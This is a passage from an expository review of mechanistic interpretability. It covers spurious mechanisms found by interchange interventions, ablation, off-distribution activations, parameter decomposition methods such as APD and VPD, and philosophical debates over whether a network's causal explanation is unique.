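The researchers first tested a deliberately nonsensical algorithm in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". Pythia-1b doesn't follow this rule, and all the subjects were singular. The researchers learned the map from 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new ones. Swapping gender strongly affected the verb's number, most of all in layer 4, and the map worked better than rotations. Because they trained swaps between subjects of the same gender to change nothing, the experiment shows that an intervention can make gender affect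 the verb's number, but it doesn't show that Pythia matches the whole algorithm.

Rotations also raised the odds of the intended verb form. In Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map multiplied those odds by about 17 in its best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12. The researchers leave open whether the rotations had found parasites there, but the rule is so absurd that other explanations seem unlikely.

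Testing on new data did not expose the problem. In another task, Llama-3.1-8B judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The researchers learned a map by which the topic, entertainment or food, controlled the sentiment. On nouns and adjectives not used to learn the map, swapping the topic made the intended answer about 37 times as likely relative to the other answer.

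Nobody would seriously propose these algorithms, so such parasites do little harm. The carry in addition is more worrying because a mechanistic interpretability benchmark had proposed it as a variable that models might use. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to 11, which carries 1 to the tens. If a model stores the carry as a variable, replacing it with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

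Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Earlier attempts to find the carry with rotations had failed, but the more flexible map succeeded, most clearly in layer 20. The researchers then used the map to try to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, which no sensible algorithm would do. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time, so the success with 10 is very weak evidence that the model uses the variable the map found.

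### Landscapes and ablation

To see what the map had done, Sutter and colleagues plotted its two special coordinates as a plane. They moved a randomly chosen prompt to each point and recorded how the output changed.

The number of the subject in ordinary subject–verb agreement is a faithful feature. Singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, so the same direction could both separate the prompts and change the output.

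For the gender rule and the carry, all the prompts lay in a middle region where moving them didn't change the output. The two classes were separated along one diagonal of the plane, and the regions where the output changed lay along the other. So giving a prompt both coordinates of one from the opposite class would not change the output. The output changes only when the swap replaces one coordinate and keeps the other, as with G and N. The prompts' positions are probably better evidence than the right angle between the diagonals, because the linear part of the map can change angles. The method is also limited to a few coordinates, because we can't draw such a picture for more.

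Interchange interventions test whether changing a variable is sufficient to change the answer. Ablation, which removes part of the activations, tests whether that part is necessary for normal behaviour. Llama's accuracy on addition was 99.1% before ablation and 98.8% after the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, varying by about 0.13 points over ten trials.

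The drop is slightly larger than for random subspaces, so the subspace may have a small causal role. But if all last digits are equally likely, 45% of additions involve a carry, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should make far more mistakes.

This still does not prove that the subspace is unused. As Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, language models can compensate for missing components, so the model may normally use a variable that it can do without. The results also do not show that Llama has no carry variable, since the model might store one non-linearly. Ablation cannot test the gender rule either, because the model never followed it.

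### Activations that no input produces

Swaps often put the network into states it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose all natural activations for a class lie within a circle of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. With enough swaps, this happens for any shape except a rectangle whose sides line up with the coordinates, or its equivalent in higher dimensions.

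They found the same thing in practice with three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and learned alignments of the kind used on Alpaca. With each method, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. They stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

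Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. A change in the null space of a layer's weights doesn't change that layer's output. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a value, a swap can make the value unnaturally large without affecting them.

Divergence can be harmful in two ways. It can activate a hidden pathway that happens to produce the predicted answer, so the experiment confirms a mechanism that the network does not normally use. It can also change behaviour that the tests don't measure, for example by breaking the network's responses to other inputs. Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A change in the null space does not affect a claim about what a layer outputs, but it can mislead someone who studies the contributions of individual weights.

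Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In the Alpaca experiment, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. The penalty may help less against parasites, because a steering direction can be active on natural inputs. Steering the activations for "the woman" toward a plural verb may make them much like those for "the women", and a check for unnatural states would then detect little difference.

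### When feature directions overlap

None of these studies examined a network whose features were known to be in superposition, so we can only infer how their results apply to such networks. Superposition should increase the number of possible parasites, since a layer that represents 100 features offers 9,900 ways to make one feature appear to control the effects of another. But interference offers some protection, because it spreads out the activations within each class, which makes the theorem's third condition harder to meet. This protection is probably small if few features are active and their directions overlap only slightly.

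The tests would also be harder to interpret. When features fill a layer, there may be no null space to remove, as Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream. They could still run their test because earlier work had identified the relevant attention heads. Without a known circuit, researchers would have to guess which directions count as unused.

In layers where features interfere, even swapping a genuine feature slightly changes the readouts of others. A linear map that amplifies differences could make this small effect look like control. Rotations cannot amplify differences, which is a reason to prefer them in these layers and to report how strongly any other map amplifies differences.

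The network that Newgas trained on pairwise ANDs would allow a direct test, since each output should depend on only one pair of features. Researchers could search for a linear map that makes the AND of features 1 and 2 control the output for features 3 and 4. If a map succeeded, the intervention would have created the causal role it reported. Researchers could then count how many of these mismatches between ANDs and outputs can be made to work as the features become more crowded.

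## Which further requirements narrow the choice?

Several further requirements can rule out rival explanations, but none yet guarantees a single explanation of a network with more features than neurons. Researchers already exclude some false matches by allowing only linear maps, testing on new inputs and checking that ablation impairs performance. They have also proposed choosing more informative experiments, making assumptions about how the network is wired, dividing up its weights instead of its activations, or favouring simple explanations.

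### Interventions on which the candidates disagree

An intervention can decide between two explanations only if they predict different results. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, choose such interventions systematically:

1. List every candidate model that fits the network's observed behaviour.
2. Give each intervention a cost, such as the number of variables it changes, and set a maximum cost, called the radius.
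3. Find the cheapest intervention within the radius on which at least two remaining candidates disagree.
4. Run it on the network and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong answer.
5. Stop when the remaining candidates agree on every intervention within the radius.

If the correct model is on the list, it stays there, because it predicts every answer. When the search stops, all remaining candidates therefore match the network on every intervention within the radius, including those not run. If several candidates remain, they can differ only in their predictions for interventions outside the radius or in details that never affect the measured output.

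The researchers tried this on images of three handwritten digits, each in red or green ink. A digit counts as large if it is at least 5. If the first digit, the pointer, is small, it selects the left of the other two digits, and if it is large, it selects the right one. The network must say whether the selected digit is large. In the images that the researchers could observe, large digits were always red and small ones always green. A network could therefore judge a digit by its shape, its colour or a combination of the two:

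| The network calls a digit large if | Small green | Large red | Small red | Large green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its shape is large | no | yes | no | yes |
| its colour is red | no | yes | yes | no |
| both hold | no | yes | no | no |
| either holds | no | yes | yes | yes |

The observed images cover only the first two columns, where all four rules agree. Four rules for each of three digits make 64 candidates.

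Researchers could recolour a digit or replace it with one of the other size, and each change counts as 1. If the selected digit is a red 9, recolouring it green distinguishes "shape" and "either" from "colour" and "both". Replacing it with a small red digit then identifies the rule. This takes two answers per digit, or six in all. With a radius of 2, the procedure never needed more than six interventions, and no other procedure can guarantee fewer, because each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list. It changed 8.6 variables on average, compared with 25.9 when interventions were chosen at random with the same stopping rule.

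Khanzadeh and colleagues tested 50 networks this way. The table shows how often the intended model, which uses shape for every digit, was wrong about edits of cost 1 or 2.

| Networks | Number | Edits the intended model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with colour always matching size | 5 | 52% |
| Trained with colour matching 99% of the time | 5 | 6% |
| Trained with colour matching 90% or 50% of the time | 10 | 1% |
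| Trained to follow randomly assigned rules | 20 | 33% |
| Trained with a hidden bypass | 10 | 52% |

The 52% figure therefore applies to the networks that judged digits by colour, not to all 50. These networks answered ordinary images perfectly. The figure follows from the task. An image allows 21 edits of cost 1 or 2, and the shape and colour rules disagree on ten of them if the left and right digits are the same size, and on twelve otherwise. The average is 52%, so the figure measures how different the two rules are, not how often training goes wrong.

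For the bypass networks, the correct model was missing from the list of candidates. Each network had a unit that encoded the pointer's size, but its output depended on the pointer through a separate path that bypassed this unit. The procedure never tests whether flipping the unit can change which digit the network selects, because all 64 candidates predict that it can. When the researchers allowed interventions on internal units, every run with a radius of 2 ended in agreement on a false model. Twenty additional random interventions exposed the error in 93% of these runs. Researchers should therefore reserve some interventions for testing predictions that all their candidates share.

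In a second version of the task, colour could take any shade between green and red, so the list of candidates was infinite. The procedure needed about 14 edits per image to bring all remaining candidates within 0.05 of each other on small changes of colour. But every network in both versions had one known unit per digit. In an ordinary network, researchers would first have to find the variables. If they are allowed to use any invertible map to find them, no choice of swaps will separate rival algorithms.

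### Assumptions that make the answer unique

Researchers can avoid listing candidates if they assume enough about the network's wiring. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) assumes that neurons influence each other only through a small number of hidden factors, each of which reads from some neurons and writes to others. The paper proves that the factors then form a high-level model that is an exact transformation of the network. Setting a single neuron's value corresponds to changing the functions that compute the factors it feeds.

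Suppose that neurons a, b and c influence neurons d, e and f as follows, where 1 marks a direct influence:

| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two factors explain this table. Factor F reads a and b and writes to d and e, while factor G reads b and c and writes to e and f. Neuron a feeds only F, so its row lists exactly the neurons F writes to. Neuron d depends only on F, so its column lists exactly the neurons F reads. Saulus and colleagues call such neurons anchors. If every factor has an anchor among both its inputs and its outputs, there is only one way to divide the table into the fewest possible factors, apart from their order.

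The theorem identifies a factor's connections but not its values. A factor that is 1 when a pair matches could equally be 0 in that case, or use any other invertible code. If each factor is a linear function of the neurons it reads, only its scale and zero point remain undetermined. Recovering the table from data also requires assuming that each factor reads at least two neurons, that no unmeasured variable influences several neurons, and that the statistical dependencies in the data reflect the wiring.

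In simulated systems that met these conditions, the factors the method learned had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. This average covers the cases where theory predicts recovery up to scale and zero point. The method also requires that the number of factors be known in advance.

Saulus and colleagues then tried it on five small networks trained to recognise multiples of 6. One of the three factors had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, the match was 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3, compared with at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7. The low score for divisibility by 3 is hard to interpret because the networks may have checked for it in some other way. The researchers leave testing whether interventions on the factors control a network's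 answers to future work.

The conditions allow some sharing that constructive abstraction would forbid, since b serves both factors in the example. But a neuron can be the reading-side anchor of only one factor, so the factors that read from a layer cannot outnumber its neurons. A layer in superposition, where later layers read more features than it has neurons, therefore cannot satisfy the assumption. The failure is even clearer in Newgas's network for pairwise ANDs, where every neuron contributes to every AND, so the table contains only 1s and a single factor explains it. The ANDs differ only in the signs and sizes of the weights, which the table leaves out.

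*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* starts with coordinates divided into blocks, each representing one concept. It proves that a re-description of the coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on these blocks exactly when it consists of an invertible change within each block, followed by any reordering in which the concepts move with their coordinates. Two researchers who agree on the blocks can therefore use different coordinates inside them without disagreeing about causal roles.

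Mixing two blocks can destroy the abstraction. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and we redescribe them as y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than setting y₁ to a constant. The change from B1 and B2 to D1 and D2 in hierarchical equality has the same form, because D2 is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2. The theorem explains why the two descriptions assign different causal roles, but it gives no reason to prefer either, since it would apply equally well to D1 and D2 if a researcher started with those.

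The paper also reports a small experiment with autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. The researchers designed an edit to a concept in one autoencoder and transferred it to four others, trained separately. The normalised error was at most 0.012 in those four, compared with 0.007 in the first. The researchers had already excluded six others because they reconstructed their inputs too poorly, and the architecture matched the way the data had been generated.

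Superposition is again a problem for this theorem, because blocks cannot overlap. A researcher could use a sparse autoencoder's features as coordinates, since these can outnumber the neurons. However, the theorem assumes that one can set each block freely, and most combinations of feature strengths would not correspond to any activations.

### Dividing the weights

The weight matrix of Adler and Shavit's network is a sum with one term for each AND, but infinitely many other sums give the same matrix. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, propose a method for choosing among such sums, called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It divides all of a network's weights into components that should meet three requirements:

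- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** on any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as few directions and layers as possible.

To enforce minimality, APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the top contributors and trains them to reproduce the original network's output. To enforce simplicity, it penalises components whose matrices have a high rank. A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind, since it responds to only one direction in its input and its output always lies along one direction.

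In the small network that stores five features in two dimensions, simplicity and minimality together favour one component per column of the weight matrix. Each column corresponds to one feature. If only feature 3 is present, the network needs only the third column, so a component with that column and zeros elsewhere is sufficient. Adding the fourth column to that component would normally raise its rank from one to two, which simplicity penalises. Splitting the third column between two components would make the network use both for one feature, which minimality penalises.

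APD's components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns (average cosine similarity 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to divide a matrix, would find at most two components here. Braun and colleagues describe training in this setting as very brittle. They had to change how they estimated contributions, although they did not need this change for a larger network with 40 features in ten dimensions.

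They also tested a network that had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. APD learned a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used the same neurons for its function as the original network did. Some components also contained part of a second function. When the researchers split the 50 neurons between two layers, APD still found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions. This experiment may not test superposition, because the researchers suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. It also seems to be the set-up that later work found not to compute in superposition.

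### From toy networks to a language model

Later versions of the method test more thoroughly whether a component is unnecessary. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and trains a second network to estimate how necessary each one is on each input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extend it to adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Both methods replace a weight matrix W with

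W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

Here v_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads, u_c is the direction it writes, and g_c is its estimated importance, between 0 and 1. A subcomponent must stay intact if g_c is 1, but if g_c is 0, the researcher may remove any part of the subcomponent, together with any combination of other unimportant subcomponents, and the output should barely change. A remainder term covers whatever the subcomponents miss, and it should also be removable. The older method chooses the values m_c at random. VPD also searches for the values that damage the output most.

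Requiring the output to stay correct when any combination of unneeded components is removed rules out some misleading decompositions. For instance, removing two components that cancel each other can be harmless when removing only one of them is harmful, so both count as necessary. The requirement also prevents a method from splitting one mechanism into several copies. Suppose a method writes W as W + W − W and uses the first copy for some inputs and the second for others. On an input that needs only the first copy, one may keep the second and remove the negative one, which leaves weights of 2W and produces the wrong output.

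Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. When they partly removed unimportant subcomponents at random, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. When they kept only the important ones, it did about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training.

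The model was much less robust to deliberately chosen removals. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 25 after 160 steps. A long enough search therefore refutes the claim that the other subcomponents are unnecessary in any combination. The researchers argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but their argument leaves open how much robustness a correct decomposition should have.

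### Does the best decomposition have to be unique?

Minimality can favour the terms that a designer used over other sums that give the same weights. The simplest version of Adler and Shavit's network needs the rank-one term for an AND only when both of its features are present. Giving each feature its own term would take two terms to do the same job. Weights and inputs together may therefore reveal a division into terms that the weights alone do not.

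In Newgas's network, a decomposition would probably find one component per feature in the first layer and one per AND in the readout. This is because a feature's column is irrelevant when the feature is absent, and an AND's readout row is nearly irrelevant when the AND is false. The weights would then divide clearly even though the neurons do not. However, no first-layer component would belong to a single AND.

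But the same requirements can also leave different decompositions tied. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a network that runs 64 circuits in superposition in layers of 21 neurons, with one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share the same source or target neurons, so the sum of their eight rank-one matrices also has rank one. A decomposition can use one component for the whole group or eight separate ones. Both options need just one component on every input, so minimality does not favor either.

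VPD breaks this tie with an extra penalty on components that the network uses often. Ignoring constants, a component that is fully necessary on n inputs adds

n × log₂(1 + n)

to this penalty. If each of the eight circuits is active on 100 inputs, the combined component costs about 7,700 and the eight separate ones about 5,300 in total, so the penalty favours separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues say that there are probably several ways to encourage simplicity and that they are not confident this one is best. A different penalty, or a different weight on it, could favour another decomposition.

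Other ties would remain. For example, if two features always occur together, the network always uses both of their columns. One can write the sum of the two corresponding rank-one matrices as a sum of two others in infinitely many ways, all with the same number of components. Bushnaq and colleagues can group subcomponents that work together into larger components, which would make this ambiguity harmless because the sum is always the same.

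Backup mechanisms create a different kind of tie, as they can for extracted circuits. If either of two components in different layers is enough to produce an answer, either one can be labeled necessary in a decomposition and the other unnecessary. Both choices meet the requirement that any combination of unnecessary components can be removed.

These methods also do not identify what a component computes, because they test only whether the network needs certain weights. To claim that a component computes B1, a researcher must still propose a high-level model and test it by changing B1's value.

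### Preferring the simplest explanation

When several explanations pass the same tests, one could choose the shortest. The minimum description length principle makes this precise by defining the best explanation of some data as the one that allows the shortest complete description of them. Braun and colleagues use it to motivate APD. A list of every neuron and weight describes a network perfectly, but it is longer than necessary if the network reuses a small number of mechanisms.

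The result depends on how one measures length. One simple measure for a causal model counts the rows in the table that defines each variable. For hierarchical equality, this gives:

| High-level model | Two possible values per item | Four possible values per item |
|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 | 12 | 36 |
| B1 only | 12 | 48 |
| D1 and D2 | 22 | 274 |

The measure ranks B1 and B2 above D1 and D2, which agrees with the intuition that the three-gate model is more natural. It also ranks the three-gate model clearly above the version without B2 when items have four possible values, but it does not distinguish between the two models when items have only two. The network's use of B2 should not depend on the number of possible values.

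Choosing the shorter algorithm can also give the wrong answer. In the experiment with P, Q and R, one of the networks used an algorithm longer than the formula "Q and (P or R)", but the formula fitted that network almost as well when the alignment map was flexible.

Including the alignment map in the description would have avoided this error, because only the wrong algorithm needed a complicated map. A fair comparison should therefore add up the lengths of the algorithm, the map and a list of the cases that the explanation gets wrong. Researchers would still have to choose how to encode each part, and that choice could decide close comparisons.

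Sparsity, which favours explanations with few active parts, is easier to measure but less reliable. Méloux and colleagues object that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their small networks. One reason is that it cannot distinguish explanations that use the same parts, such as the 24 interpretations of one of their circuits.

Requiring sparsity can even favour a worse description. Suppose a network represents colour and shape separately, for objects in ten colours and ten shapes. A dictionary with a feature for each colour and each shape has 20 features, two of which are active for any object. A dictionary with a feature for each combination has 100 features, but only one is active. The second is sparser, so a sparsity requirement selects it, although it is five times as large and doesn't show that colour and shape are separate. Specifying the active features takes about 6.6 bits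 in both cases, so a measure that also counts the size of the dictionary would rank the first higher.

### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can check whether these requirements select the right explanation by testing them on networks whose mechanisms they know. They can build such a network by setting its weights by hand or by rewarding it during training for using a chosen mechanism. These tests can expose a bad method, as the experiment with P, Q and R did for flexible alignment maps.

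Success is harder to interpret, partly because the researchers may have used the method's own standards to choose the right answer. In the network with five features, Braun and colleagues argue that the columns of the weight matrix are reasonable candidates for the true mechanisms because they are faithful, minimal and simple. APD searches for components with these same properties, so its success shows that the search works in this case but gives little independent evidence that the properties identify mechanisms.

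A network may also not use the mechanism planted in it. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained the special unit in their bypass networks to indicate the pointer's size, and it did so correctly for 99% of the digits whose colour did not match their size. A researcher who checked only what the unit responded to would have concluded that the planting had worked, but the networks' output depended on the pointer's colour. Planted mechanisms therefore must pass an intervention test before serving as a standard for other methods.

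Khanzadeh and colleagues trained 20 networks to follow randomly assigned rules, and the procedure's conclusions were correct for every edit within the radius. This shows that the procedure can recover such rules from a complete list of candidates. But they had built each network with a separate unit for every digit, so the test did not show that the procedure could find variables spread over shared neurons.

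Ordinary training may also produce mechanisms that no one would think to plant. The networks trained with colour matching size 99% of the time had the same separate units, but the researchers had not assigned them a rule for combining shape and colour. These networks' judgements of digits with mismatched colours varied with whose handwriting it was, and for 8% of the images none of the 64 candidates was correct.

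## Does a mechanism have to be unique to be real?

A mechanism can be real even if there are other correct ways to divide the network, as long as the alternatives predict the same result for every experiment. Explanations that predict different results cannot all be correct, even if they have passed the same tests so far. It is harder to decide what to call the mechanism when several explanations remain.

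### Realism, pluralism and a shared core

Realists hold that a network has one correct division into mechanisms, and that several explanations pass only because the tests are weak. Their best argument is that some competing explanations fail stricter tests. In one of the small XOR networks, either of two neurons seemed to stand for "A or B", but an intervention on two variables at once would rule out both claims. A trained network also has fixed weights, which determine what it would do in any experiment, so explanations that imply different results for the same experiment cannot all be true.

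The feeling that there must be one answer is weaker evidence. Méloux and colleagues attribute it partly to people's preference for a single coherent account and their discomfort with unresolved alternatives. They also cite work on how hard it is to compute answers to questions about circuits, which suggests researchers may never be able to single out one explanation. A realist can accept this, because a fact can exist even if finding it would take too much computation.

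Pluralists hold that different divisions serve different questions. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) builds on an earlier proof that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well, with a translation between them. This suggests that no set is the correct one. Causal claims are still not arbitrary, because they can be checked relative to a given set of variables. In hierarchical equality, "the left pair matches" affects the answer relative to the variables B1 and B2 but not relative to D1 and D2, and a researcher can check both statements. Woodward's interventionist definition of causation was originally relative to a set of variables. He later dropped that restriction, and *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends it.

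Pluralism accounts for only some of the rival explanations that researchers have counted. Explanations are usually compatible because they serve different goals or leave out different details. Méloux and colleagues deliberately held both fixed by explaining one behaviour with one method at a time. A pluralist must therefore show that the remaining explanations are re-descriptions of each other, or that the people who use them want to know different things.

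A compromise is to define the mechanism as whatever all passing explanations share, so that it doesn't depend on any choice a researcher could have made differently. For the two descriptions of hierarchical equality, the shared part includes every prediction that stays the same when one description is translated into the other, but not the claim that "the left pair matches" is a direct cause of the answer.

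However, the shared part may be too small to explain anything. In the largest Pythia model, for example, the connections common to all five conditions did poorly by themselves. The shared part also shrinks whenever a bad explanation passes the test. If researchers allow every invertible alignment map, nearly every algorithm that solves the task passes, and these algorithms have only their answers in common. The compromise therefore needs good tests as much as realism does.

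### Which variables make better causes?

Philosophers of science have proposed grounds for preferring one true causal claim to another. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, discusses three:

- **Stability:** the relationship continues to hold when background conditions change.
- **Proportionality:** changes in the cause line up with changes in the effect, and the description of the cause contains no irrelevant detail.
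- **Specificity:** the relationship comes close to one cause having one effect.

The standard example of proportionality is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet target, "the target was red" is a better explanation than "the target was scarlet", because any other shade of red would have had the same effect.

These grounds can separate two computations that share all their neurons. Suppose a layer without a ReLU has two neurons, one holding B1 + B2 and the other B1 − B2, with B1 and B2 as in the three-gate model. The network has a separate output for each comparison. It computes B1 as half the sum of the two neurons and B2 as half their difference, so each output uses both neurons.

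Changing B1 moves both neurons but affects only the first output. Changing one neuron alone by 1 changes both outputs by half a unit. B1 and B2 are therefore better variables than the individual neurons by the criterion of specificity. They are also better by proportionality, because when the first neuron is at 1, exactly one pair matches, but the neuron's value doesn't determine which one. Stability doesn't distinguish between the two choices, since each of these changes has the same effect whatever the starting values.

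The verdict can change if the network uses the same layer for something else. Suppose a second network has this layer but reports only whether the two pairs have the same relation. D1 equals B1, and D2 is 1 when B1 and B2 are equal. The table shows what happens when a researcher flips B1 or B2 while holding the other fixed, and likewise for D1 and D2.

| Variable flipped | Output "left pair matches" | Output "right pair matches" | Output "same relation" |
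|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | changes | stays | changes |
| B2 | stays | changes | changes |
| D1 | changes | changes | stays |
| D2 | stays | changes | changes |

In the network with two outputs, B1 and B2 each have one effect, while D1 has two, so specificity favours B1 and B2. In the network with one output, D2 is the only cause of the answer, and specificity favours D1 and D2. Proportionality also favours them, because D2 matches the answer exactly. Stability seems to favour them too, since changing B2 reverses B1's effect on the answer, while the answer always equals D2. This is awkward because D2 is barely distinct from the answer itself.

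Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, found a similar weakness in proportionality. A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan is as proportional to the pigeon's pecking as one whose values are red and not red. Requiring a variable's values to cover every possibility would exclude the first. But if food, tickling and electrical stimulation of the brain also make the pigeon peck, the best cause under that requirement is "a red target, food, tickling or stimulation", which explains very little. D2 is disjunctive in the same way, because it is 1 if both pairs match or if neither does.

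Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, replies with a revised version of proportionality, which favors the claims that show most fully what the effect depends on. He would also keep causes separate if we can vary or disrupt each one independently. A blindfold would stop the pigeon's response to red but not its response to tickling, and citing a single combined cause hides this difference. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, a researcher can disable the neurons that compare the left pair and leave the right comparison working, which is a reason to prefer B1 and B2. If the two comparisons share all their neurons, damage to any neuron affects both. The researcher would then need another way to disrupt only one, such as further training that changes just that comparison.

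Woodward's revised version also applies only after someone has specified the effect. If a researcher treats the first network's two outputs as one effect with four possible values, a single variable with four values matches it perfectly. Whether the layer contains one mechanism or two then depends on how the researcher divides the behaviour.

When features interfere, a description's stability is a matter of degree. In the illustrative network with 40,000 neurons, a description with one variable for each AND is stable on sparse inputs but fails when a researcher turns on many related ANDs at once. Researchers can use stability to rank descriptions by how widely they hold, but they still have to decide how wide a range is enough.

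### Which parts belong to a mechanism?

In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the activity of the whole, and changing the activity of the whole changes the part. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) recounts his example of blood flow in the brain. Blood flow changes when people perform a mental task, but preventing its increase does not prevent them from performing the task. Craver therefore excludes blood flow from the mechanism.

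A researcher can run both halves of this test on a neural network by choosing an input that produces the behaviour, recording which neurons respond, and then changing those neurons. In the layer that holds B1 + B2 and B1 − B2, both neurons pass the test for both comparisons. It is reasonable to count both neurons as parts of both mechanisms, but the two mechanisms then have the same list of parts. In Newgas's network for pairwise ANDs, the same reasoning could give 4,950 mechanisms that each contain all 1,000 neurons.

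The test does better if a part can be a direction in activation space. Changing whether the left pair matches changes B1, and changing B1 affects only the first output, so B1 belongs to one mechanism and not the other. The test also excludes values that a researcher can read from a layer but no later layer uses, for the same reason it excludes blood flow. However, the researcher must choose the directions before applying the test.

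The main objection to mutual manipulability is that any change to a whole activity is also a direct change to at least one of its parts, because the whole consists of them. Woodward's theory, however, requires an ideal intervention on the whole to affect the parts only through the whole. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that Craver's test then implies either that mechanisms have no parts in his sense or that being a part is a form of causation. Krickel describes the critics as charging Craver with inconsistency, because he uses a theory of causation to define a relation that he says is not causal. According to *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, interventions that change whole and part together also do not settle which parts belong to the mechanism.

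Craver and colleagues responded with a new account in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021). They define the activity by its input and output, and its components are whatever lies causally between them. As Baumgartner and Casini explain, three experiments are together enough to show that something is a component:

1. Start the activity but block the component, and the output changes or disappears.
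2. Stimulate the component, and the output appears.
3. Start the activity normally, and both the component's activity and the output appear.

The component must also behave similarly, and within a similar range, in all three. This suits neural networks because researchers can set the input directly, and because the matching condition would cast doubt on results that depend on activations no input produces.

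Baumgartner and Casini object that the new account turns the search for components into an ordinary search for causes between input and output. This is a serious problem for Craver, who wanted a distinct kind of explanation, but it matters less for causal abstraction, which is a search for such causes anyway. Their other objection is more damaging to causal abstraction, because it is that the account cannot be used to tell where a mechanism ends, since something can fail the three experiments and still be part of it.

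### The comparison with classical mechanics

Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world with different basic quantities and make the same predictions. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian uses the position x and the velocity v, and the Hamiltonian uses the position and the momentum p:

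L = ½mv² − ½kx²

H = p²/2m + ½kx²

The Lagrangian L implies that mv changes at the rate −kx. The Hamiltonian H implies that p changes at the rate −kx and that x changes at the rate p/m. Since p = mv, these equations describe the same motion. Pushing the mass to a new speed is an intervention on v in the Lagrangian formulation and on p in the Hamiltonian one, and both predict the motion that follows.

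The analogy works for B1 and B2 compared with D1 and D2, because one can translate every intervention from one description into the other. It does not work for explanations that agree only on the experiments run so far. In the task with coloured digits, for example, recolouring one digit could separate the shape rule from the colour rule, whereas no such experiment can separate the two formulations of mechanics.

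Many of the explanations in the XOR networks, like the rival rules for digits, differ about states that no ordinary input produces but that an intervention could create. These differences show that the tests were incomplete, as the realist argues. The comparison with mechanics supports pluralism only for descriptions that still fit equally well after every relevant intervention.

### Mistakes and exact models

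If we always chose the most accurate model, we could never say that a network misrepresents anything, because we could redefine a variable to fit any mistake. For a state to represent a property, Geiger and colleagues require that the state carry information about the property, that the system use that information for the task, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property. Many philosophical accounts of representation include this last condition.

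Suppose a network that compares facial expressions treats a smile and a smirk as the same. An exact model of the network includes this mistake. That is a difficulty for a realist who identifies the true mechanism with the best-fitting model and also wants to say that the network represents sameness. A pluralist can use the exact model to predict the network's answer for a smile and a smirk, and the simpler three-gate model to predict how it will handle untested expressions. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may generally be more useful for prediction.

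None of this determines how many mistakes a simple model may leave out. Ten expressions form 45 pairs of different expressions. One mistake among those pairs looks like an exception, and 20 would suggest that the network compares something else, but there is no obvious cutoff.

### Removing a component

The choice between explanations matters most when someone wants to change the network. Suppose a network produces an unwanted output whenever a certain word appears. Two components, J and K, each have the value 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. The output is

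ReLU(J + K) − ReLU(J + K − 1)

which is 1 if at least one component is active. One researcher claims that J alone causes the output and K plays no part. Another claims that either component is enough.

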